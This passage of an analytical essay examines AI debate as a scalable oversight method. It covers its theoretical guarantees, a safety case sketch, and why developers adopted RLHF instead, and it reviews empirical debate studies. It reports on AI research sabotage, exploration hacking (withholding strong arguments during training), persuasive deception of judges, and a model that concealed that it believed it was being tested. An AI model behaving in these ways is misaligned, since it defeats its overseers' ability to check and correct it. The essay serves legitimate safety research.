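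The 2018 theorem already covered debates that skip most of a long argument, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. Prover-estimator debate extended this kind of guarantee to debaters with limited power, but the result has several weaknesses. The guarantee holds on average over questions, so it doesn't show that honesty wins on any particular one. It also applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator's reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. Most important for training, the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one with an algorithm that nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers.

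The first version of the proof was also wrong because it used a mistaken definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026. A developer waiting for a sound proof of this kind would have had to wait another year after the first announcement.

### The October 2026 protocol

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of questions (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*). The proposer splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the conclusion depends too delicately on individual subclaims, the critic can show this, and the proposer loses. Otherwise the critic draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judge can settle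 a single small question.

The critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If the proposer's claim is false and the argument passes the test for delicacy, the draw selects a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ levels, the critic wins with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean checking nearly a million subclaims.

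This guarantee holds for every individual question, not just on average. It also restores the original proposal's promise that following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect training to find such an equilibrium more easily than one in which the critic must adapt to a particular proposer. This is plausible, since a fixed target is easier to learn than a moving one, but they don't prove it.

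The proposer still loses with the chain of 100 steps, whether or not the chain is sound, because its conclusion is too delicate. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can consult human judgment only by asking questions needs on the order of $\rho^d$ questions to find the flaw in such an argument, so a cleverer protocol of this kind wouldn't remove the limit. Some famous theorems about checking long proofs avoid similar limits, but they rely on access to the code of the checking procedure, which human judgment doesn't have.

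It is uncertain how much this excludes in practice. Long arguments in which every step must hold are typical of mathematics, where a program can often check the proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. If most questions fall into one of these groups, the missing class may not matter much, but nobody has shown that they do.

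### When judges err in the same direction

All of these protocols end with a human answer, and the proofs rely on that answer being correct, or at least correct more often than not. Training will steer debates toward any systematic mistakes people make, so those mistakes won't cancel out over many debates the way random ones do.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposed a partial fix. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share $\epsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic may then overrule the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when some argument for the claim would survive any such set of errors. Irving was not confident that a similar result holds for debaters with limited computing power.

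The share also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might produce strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how to measure $\epsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply suggested raising $\epsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a bit, which sets $\epsilon$ by what is competitive instead of what is safe.

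Experiments with human evaluators give some reason to worry. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods succeed, and found that the evaluators' knowledge, which the models lacked, had probably contributed to the good results. This advantage will shrink as models improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the related problem that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a source of error. An argument based on 67 drug studies is much weaker if 40 of them used the same faulty data.

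### What a developer would still have to defend

A proof about a protocol is only part of an argument that a particular model is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches the rest. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The company trained the agent through debate and keeps training it that way while using it.

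| Claim the developer must defend | Support in the sketch | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has come close to the equilibrium of the debate game | Rewards that have leveled off, and a proof that training can solve much simpler games efficiently | A comparable result for large neural networks, and evidence that the models aren't holding back strong arguments |
| Near that equilibrium, the system is almost always correct | A proof for the debate protocol | Evidence that real research questions have stable arguments, and a limit on systematic judge error |
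| The error rate stays low during use | Continued debate training on the system's actual work | Evidence that the updates are frequent and reliable enough |
| The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster | An isolated data center that the company resets after each run | An argument for settings in which a few mistakes could do great harm |

The first claim depends on ruling out exploration hacking. A model might avoid certain strong arguments during training, such as counterarguments it is hiding from people, so that training never reinforces them. Rewards would then level off as if the model had reached the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for ruling this out, such as continuing to train one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, it probably wasn't holding back. But they write that they don't currently know how to get robust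 assurance.

They left some of the boxes for evidence blank, including the one for the stability of real questions, and judged that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch. They wrote it before prover-estimator debate was published in any form, and the proofs of 2025 and 2026 have since filled part of the second row. The first row is almost as empty as it was. Even a complete case would leave out some harms. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters who follow the rules and answer honestly may still disclose, through the transcript, information they shouldn't.

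This standard is very demanding because it is meant for a system that may be smarter than its overseers and may be working against them. A developer that only wanted a better reward for a chatbot could try debate without defending any of the four claims, and measure whether the chatbot improved. Whether missing theory helped keep debate out of production training therefore depends on how it would have affected developers' decisions, and it could have done so in at least three ways.

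### Did developers refuse to train without a guarantee?

Some public evidence is consistent with this. Google DeepMind has published theory on debate since 2023. Buhl and colleagues note that the company has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar commitments. A developer basing a safety case on debate would need the proofs. But these commitments concern justifying the use of very capable systems, and they don't restrict which training methods a company may try. Buhl and colleagues also describe their sketch as the first whose central evidence is theory about training, so developers had little experience meeting such a requirement.

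Irving's description of the developers points the other way. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that they do hardly any theory because their experience with machine learning has taught them that experiments work. He said they used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but still don't. Companies with these habits are unlikely to have been waiting for a theorem, and they released models trained with RLHF without one. When OpenAI's CriticGPT team expressed doubts about earlier debate research, it asked for more realistic tests, not proofs. In 2023, Anthropic rewarded models for winning debates, using a design that no theorem covered.

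The dates are weaker evidence, but they also count slightly against the idea that developers refused to use debate without a proof. Doubly-efficient debate came with a guarantee in 2023, and no known adoption followed, though the guarantee may have covered too few questions to matter much. The October 2026 protocol covers more, but it is too recent for a lack of adoption to mean anything. Overall, it seems unlikely that any developer was ready to use debate and held back only because it lacked a proof.

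### Did the gap foretell a practical failure?

Developers might ignore theory and still run into the problem it describes. If so, debate would have stayed out of production because it didn't work, and the missing proof would have been an early sign. Obfuscated arguments are the best evidence for this view, since people discovered how to make them by playing the debate game. Irving says the team had been quickly finding and fixing flaws until it got stuck on this one, and that there is still no good solution. He expects the same problem in other forms of scalable oversight, including Constitutional AI, once models are much stronger than their supervisors.

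Some evidence from trained models also fits the worry that an equilibrium can exist without training finding it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on prover-estimator debate and found that the provers hardly changed and the estimators didn't reliably improve. However, their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that the failures observed in models mostly aren't obfuscation, the failure predicted in theory. Obfuscation requires long arguments with many parts, made by debaters who can keep track of them. Irving says that models debating back and forth still lose accuracy after a few turns. Anthropic's earliest attempts failed because the models didn't engage with each other, and its 2023 design had only one statement per side. Debaters that can't sustain an argument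 over five turns won't win by making a hundred-step argument. Irving also says developers aren't dealing with some of these theoretical obstacles partly because they don't appear at the current scale.

At least one method related to debate has also worked without a theoretical guarantee. Li and colleagues mention 2025 work by Shao and colleagues on large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes that criticism. The two models aren't necessarily competing for reward, and mathematics is easier to judge than most subjects. Still, this work makes it harder to believe that the open problems in the theory prevent every exchange of arguments from working in practice. The theory may well be right about how debate will fail with much stronger models, but that wouldn't explain why developers chose not to use it for weaker ones.

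### Did researchers stop too early?

The third possibility is that the gap discouraged the people who would otherwise have made debate work. The evidence for this is more direct, at least for OpenAI. Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that they had no fix for the gap, and that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments short or sturdy enough for debate to check. They had begun to consider a different approach, "learning the prior," as a way to trust what models learn from data without verifying each case through debate. They thought machine learning experiments or theory would suit this better than further experiments with people. In April 2021 Barnes, still at OpenAI, discussed imitative generalization on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an addition to debate. So the researchers hadn't dismissed debate, but they were looking to other methods for what it lacked. OpenAI's best-known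 later work in this area, on summary critiques and CriticGPT, used critics but didn't have them debate an opponent.

It's less clear that the theoretical problem caused this. Language models in 2020 were poor debaters, so an engineering project might have stalled even with a perfect theory. Critic models were also immediately useful for checking human raters' work, which would have made them attractive in any case.

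Elsewhere, the gap in theory didn't stop people from working on debate. In a talk titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman called debate between AIs with a human moderator the "main agenda" in his line of work, and credited a collaborator at Anthropic with helping to write it up. Anthropic later trained debaters. Irving and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, and later at the AI Security Institute, treated obfuscated arguments as a reason to do more research. But the gap may have influenced what kind of research they did. Theorists who might have helped engineers build a training system spent years looking for a better protocol, and proofs and a safety case don't produce a system that a product team can use.

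The most plausible way missing theory could have held debate back is by discouraging researchers at OpenAI, but this supports only part of the claim that a convincing guarantee would have brought debate into production. A fix in 2020 would probably have kept OpenAI's project going longer. But the researchers would have faced the same incoherent debaters that Anthropic did, and would still have had to show that debate made a model better.

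## What RLHF's release without guarantees shows

RLHF had no guarantee either, and OpenAI released models trained with it. This gives a short argument against the idea that developers were waiting for a proof:

1. If leading developers refused to use any training method in production without a guarantee, they would have refused to use RLHF.
2. They used RLHF.
3. So they had no such rule.

The argument is valid, and nobody disputes its second premise. The first premise would fail if RLHF had a guarantee, but it has none. Its formulas describe how to fit a reward model to people's choices and how to raise the score that model gives. No theorem connects a high score with a correct answer, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe." The first premise would also fail if developers demanded proofs for some methods and not for others. That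 possibility is harder to dismiss, because RLHF and debate are meant to deliver different things.

RLHF's release is evidence that developers had no strict rule against releasing methods without guarantees, but it doesn't rule out other ways missing theory could have held debate back. Suppose a developer with such a rule would have made an exception for RLHF 2% of the time, and a developer without one would have released it 80% of the time. Its release then divides the odds that the developer had the rule by 40. But missing theory could also have been a sign that debate would fail in practice, or it could have discouraged researchers. Neither explanation requires a rule about proofs, and developers would have been just as likely to release RLHF in those cases, so its release is no evidence against them.

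### What OpenAI could measure in 2022

OpenAI had no proof for RLHF, but it had measured a large improvement. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare responses to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. The contractors preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training on demonstrations and then with RLHF had improved the contractors' ratings more than making the model 100 times larger.

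The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, but InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons. Some of InstructGPT's advantage came from training on demonstrations, but it also beat a model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time, so reinforcement learning clearly helped too.

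Many of these judgments came from the same contractors whose comparisons had trained the reward model, so InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of about 40 people. To check this, the researchers hired other contractors who had contributed no training data, and the new contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

Human preference was also a sensible measure for this product. About 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which has no answer key, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0, and InstructGPT beat them in 78% and 79% of comparisons, respectively. RLHF trained the model to produce responses people prefer, and the company would judge the result by nearly the same measure, so any success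 was very likely to be visible.

On tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%). RLHF initially made the model worse at some academic tests, and the researchers reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. They called such losses an alignment tax and warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption." The additional training took a small fraction of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

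Hired contractors aren't paying customers, though, and the paper has no sales figures. ChatGPT is better evidence of commercial value. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 as a free research preview, trained with the same methods as InstructGPT apart from slight differences in data collection. ChatGPT's success may explain why RLHF became standard elsewhere, but not why OpenAI first adopted it, since InstructGPT came earlier.

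People disagree about how much of that success was due to RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argued that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' revenue at the time, and that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. This baffled a commenter, because RLHF seemed to be almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and later cited a UBS estimate that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was much easier to use, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

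The commenter then pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's badly behaved Bing chatbot, which another commenter guessed had gone through supervised training but not RLHF. If so, Sydney was an example of a chatbot without RLHF, and a poor product. Someone else blamed its behavior on low-quality training data. Neither side had a controlled comparison, and Christiano had some reason to play down RLHF's commercial importance, because he was answering the charge that his work had sped up dangerous progress.

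The product-value explanation doesn't depend on who was right. Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI already had preference results good enough to justify using RLHF in a product. The explanation's other claim, that debate promised no comparable improvement, needs more care because some of the people who developed RLHF had expected debate to follow it.

### What Christiano planned after RLHF

Christiano worked on RLHF without thinking it would be enough. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of a model's actions, and because a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to respond. He had long been interested in possible remedies, including amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and copies of the model answer them. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly.

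Amplification and debate also need a way to learn from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on such judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in the deeper problems that would arise later. He worked on RLHF to show that such training was practical and to encourage work on solving those problems.

Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 with a similar plan, to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. The first attempt to use RLHF on a language model, that summer, didn't look promising enough to scale up. The researchers tried again with better models, and Irving's team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Christiano's follow-up, the method seemed ready for production. Christiano had hoped to finish the first project by mid-2018 and start building a prototype of amplification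 by the end of that year. He later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

Christiano was much further off about debate. In a comment on the 2023 post, he wrote that he had expected debate and methods that break questions into parts to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He had underestimated the size they would need by a factor of about 100. He wrote that most of the proposed follow-ups to RLHF hadn't worked that well even with GPT-3.

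The comparison with RLHF is probably the most useful evidence in Christiano's account. RLHF and debate began at the same company, with some of the same people, and neither had a guarantee. RLHF also failed at first. The difference, according to Christiano, is that the language models of 2019 and 2020 were good enough for RLHF but not for debate. His estimate is a recollection in a comment thread, and "working in interesting ways" is not a measured threshold, but he had good reason to want debate to work.

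OpenAI also lost two of debate's original proponents before InstructGPT came out in 2022. Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory. Others on the team had begun applying RLHF to products, in an effort that Ryan Lowe came to lead. The InstructGPT paper still described RLHF as an important building block for debate and similar proposals. Christiano's return to theory fits the idea that the unsolved problems drew researchers away from building a debate system, although he doesn't give that as his reason. But he also knew about serious theoretical problems with RLHF when he built it.

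### Constitutional AI has the same gap

Constitutional AI is a closer comparison with debate than RLHF is, because it uses models to supervise models, whereas RLHF's contractors could judge most of the responses without help. Irving told 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments threaten Constitutional AI and amplification as well as debate.

The problem, as he describes it, doesn't require two debaters. A very capable model may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding even decisive evidence against it. Suppose that in Constitutional AI, a model must judge which of two investment analyses better fits the principle "be accurate." One has a long, persuasive argument with a flaw that neither its author nor the judge can locate. The judge picks it, and training makes such arguments more common. Unlike debate, Constitutional AI has no opponent looking for the flaw.

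Anthropic used Constitutional AI in production. If Constitutional AI and debate both lack theoretical guarantees, that gap alone can't explain why Anthropic adopted Constitutional AI and kept debate in research. A simpler possible explanation is that debate is harder to adopt. A company that already runs RLHF can switch to AI feedback with few other changes, while debate needs models that can argue and judges that can follow them. Amplification is also complicated, and it isn't known to have reached production either.

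The comparison is imperfect, because the same gap may have looked more urgent in debate. Irving thinks Constitutional AI will probably run into trouble, but only with much stronger models. In debate, the problem had already appeared in OpenAI's experiments with people. A researcher deciding what to work on next could reasonably have concluded that debate had failed a test, while the trouble with Constitutional AI was still a distant worry.

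Constitutional AI and debate also differ in how much they lose without a proof. Constitutional AI can be useful while people are still able to judge most responses, because it saves them time. Debate was supposed to work after people lost that ability, and if it doesn't, a developer may see little reason to go to the extra trouble. The use of Constitutional AI is therefore strong evidence that developers don't refuse all unproven methods, but weaker evidence against the idea that a proof matters more for debate.

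### How developers decide that a method works

Irving distinguishes several ways to learn about models that don't exist yet. Developers can train and study the most capable models possible today, design small experiments that reproduce a problem they expect later, or write a mathematical model of the future system and reason about it. He thinks the leading developers mainly study their strongest models and might turn out to be right. He worries, though, that none of their evidence comes from systems beyond human level.

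Resolution, the organization Irving co-founded, makes a similar criticism in its launch announcement. It describes most developers' approaches to alignment as "essentially reactive", saying that they work but give little insight into when they will fail. Resolution was raising money for theoretical research, so it had an interest in making this criticism.

Still, developers describe their own methods in much the same way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, so the company relies on proxies: fixed sets of tests, observations of models in production, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behavior. A central research question for OpenAI is how well these measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations. It has some encouraging evidence from a recent study, in which models that did better on a test also tended to do better in production.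 This is the kind of evidence RLHF had, applied to safety.

Anthropic's use of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is another example. Its interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, even though the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

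Such tools may have little theory to support them. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which one model is trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a further model is trained to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Anthropic nevertheless used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

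Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems it can attack directly, using experiments to measure progress.

These examples are weaker evidence about training methods than about developers' general attitude. If a monitor misses something, the model stays the same and another safeguard may catch the problem, whereas a faulty reward changes the model itself. Developers might therefore accept an unreliable monitor but want better assurance for a reward, although they did accept RLHF's unreliable reward.

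### When nobody can check the answer

A good reply to the argument from RLHF is that a developer could consistently accept experiments as evidence for RLHF but want a proof for debate. RLHF could do without a proof because people could see that it helped when they compared two responses and liked one better. Debate is supposed to help most on questions where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. If debate training failed there, the model might learn to give false answers that sound convincing, and its ratings might even go up.

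Irving also argues that developers can recover more easily from mistakes in capabilities than from mistakes in alignment, even if both happen equally often, say in 20% of model generations. If a mistake leaves a model weak, people eventually notice that it does its job badly, and the developer fixes it. A mistake in aligning a superintelligent model might leave no chance to try again.

But researchers can choose questions whose answers they know and hide the answers from the judge. They can then train one model through debate and another through AI feedback, using the same judge for both, and check both models' answers against the known ones. Anthropic kept the judge ignorant in its 2023 experiments by hiding a passage from it, and OpenAI did something similar when it planted bugs for its reviewers to find.

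Such a test needn't be large. Suppose the model trained with AI feedback gets 70% of 1,000 hidden answers right, and the debate-trained model gets 78%. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about two percentage points, so a gap of eight would be convincing even without a theorem.

AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself, had a check of this kind. Irving says that during its development a version sometimes reached an apparently superhuman rating against itself and its earlier versions, then lost badly to a human player. The developers changed something and tried again. They could tell when self-play had gone wrong, even without a proof, because they tested the program against an opponent from outside the training process.

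For mathematics problems with answer keys and code with good tests, a developer can train on the known answers directly and has no use for debate. In many other fields, experts can establish the right answer, but only slowly and at great expense. A company might pay lawyers to settle 1,000 difficult questions about contracts for a test, but it would be much harder to pay them for the far larger number that training takes. On work like this, a debate-trained model could be visibly more accurate than its rivals, and customers would have a reason to pay for it.

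The reply is much stronger for rare and dangerous failures. A model that gives a dangerous answer 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving none on a test of 1,000 questions, but it would give about 3,000 in a million answers. This calculation assumes that the test questions resemble those the model will get later. A model more capable than its supervisors might also recognize the test, or find arguments that none of the weaker debaters in the experiment could have made.

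Experience with RLHF gives mixed evidence on whether good behavior carries over to new kinds of questions. Almost all of InstructGPT's training data was in English, but when Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French. Given the same request, GPT-3 only produced more story prompts. At DeepMind, Irving worked on Sparrow, a model that answered factual questions and had mostly learned to avoid racist statements. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. In both cases, people could see what had happened by reading the results, but they might not be able to do so on questions beyond human ability.

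A proof could help here, though it wouldn't replace experiments. Resolution hopes for an asymptotic guarantee that, with enough training time and data, the chance of unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level. Such results exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for them. Instead, it plans to make assumptions about the training process and prove what follows. Resolution concedes in its announcement that experiments could strengthen confidence even after a formal proof.

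A developer might therefore reasonably refuse to rely on debate to supervise a superintelligent model until it had a better theory. But the lack of one would not be a reason to avoid using debate to train a model for contract work, where experts could check a sample of the answers and the company could go back to the previous model if the new one's answers were worse.

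## Whether debate worked when it was tried

A simpler explanation is that developers didn't use debate because experiments gave them little reason to. The published results are mixed and depend largely on what each experiment measured.

In most studies of debate, researchers had people or already trained models debate, then counted how often a judge picked the right answer. Fewer studies trained models by rewarding them for winning debates, and the early ones still measured only the judge's accuracy. A developer mainly needs to know whether the trained model gives better answers on its own, and none of the main studies of debate measured that before 2026. Accurate judging is a good sign for training, because the judge's verdict becomes the reward. But a model in training adapts to the judge's weaknesses, which doesn't happen in tests of already trained models.

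### Early tests with human readers

The early studies used hard questions from the QuALITY dataset about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. 194 crowdworkers chose between the two answers after at most 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw short extracts the writers had picked as evidence, and others saw both the extracts and the arguments.

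On questions where both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting, workers were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with extracts and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding arguments didn't improve it further. Parrish and colleagues didn't consider this strong evidence against debate, partly because the two writers of the arguments hadn't replied to each other.

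Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that possibility in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They added counterarguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and counterarguments, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing is not an obvious explanation.

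In both of those studies judges could look at the story, so debate had to be more useful than a few minutes of reading. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

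This was the first clear success with arguments in ordinary language, but the debaters were people. When Michael and colleagues replaced them with GPT-4 and kept human judges, the judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is not a detectable difference.

The transcripts show why GPT-4 did badly. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, against 2.5 for people. GPT-4 was also worse at deception. As a consultant arguing for a wrong answer, it fooled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Consultancy therefore looked safer with GPT-4 than it would with a more skilled deceiver, which made debate's advantage harder to see.

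### When the judge can't see the evidence

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got good results from AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They kept the story hidden from the judges, and a program verified the quotations. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive. These experiments tested judging and didn't train the debaters through debate.

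| Study and debaters | Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, human writers, two turns | People who could look at the story | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, people | People who could not see the story | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People who could not see the story | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
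| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | AI models that could not see the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | People who could not see the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different strengths. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This matters because training makes models more persuasive to the judge, and the result suggests that in a debate the extra skill helps the honest side more.

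But an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% for debate. A developer who has the relevant document can give it to the judge. Hiding it creates an information gap between debater and judge that is easy to measure, but developers care about a gap in ability, where the judge has the same material and can't reason about it as well.

Google DeepMind tested this more directly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). The study used nine tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from a small open model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. When the judge had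 the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting a weaker judge answer alone.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged, because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge agrees with the consultant in 72 cases out of 100. Only 50 of the consultant's answers are right, so the judge has accepted at least 22 wrong ones and can't score above 78%. A model trained with RLHF chooses its own answers and often gets more than half of them right, so agreeing with it leads to fewer errors.

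Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the models choose which answer to defend. A judge hearing from a single consultant was about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In debate, the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one, so a reward based on debate would be less likely to reinforce a model's existing mistakes than one based on consultancy. They remained optimistic about debate, but noted that they had no direct evidence about training.

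### Training models to win

Anthropic trained debaters in 2023, but researchers have interpreted the results differently. Kenton and colleagues called them promising, while Arnesen, Rein and Michael wrote in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that earlier training had failed to make judges significantly more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate hidden QuALITY stories. The model first imitated transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of a debate, and the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had adapted to predict human verdicts, supplied the reward $r$. This was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. Training aimed to make the model prefer speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ with probability

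$$P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,r(y_0)-\gamma\,r(y_1)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in RLHF's reward model and $\gamma$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences count. With $\gamma = 10$, if one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 60%, the target is a 73% preference for the better speech. The calculation doesn't use the right answer to the question.

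After this training, the judge was four percentage points more accurate. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement. But most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy disappeared when the judge read arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who had not seen each other's case, so the judge had gained more from reading both sides than from reading their replies to each other.

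Neither project could show that debate improved a model's answers, because the researchers had assigned the answers. By the end of 2024, debate had helped judges mostly when it gave them evidence they couldn't otherwise see, and no one had published an example of a model that answered better because of debate.

### Whether a critic helps a weaker judge

The 2026 experiments are closer to what a developer would do, because the proposer writes its own answer and the judge sees the whole problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested judging on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

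The main measure was macro-F1, which averages two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct with the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debater and judge | Share each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from debate |
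|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |

For debate to work, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. A large gap in problem-solving ability wasn't enough, since debate had no effect with Qwen3.5-35B even though it solved 13 percentage points more of the problems than its judge did. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, which is useful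 for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. One critique provided most of the benefit, which makes OpenAI's choice of single critiques look sensible, at least for finished models. The rule about critics and judges is a good hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

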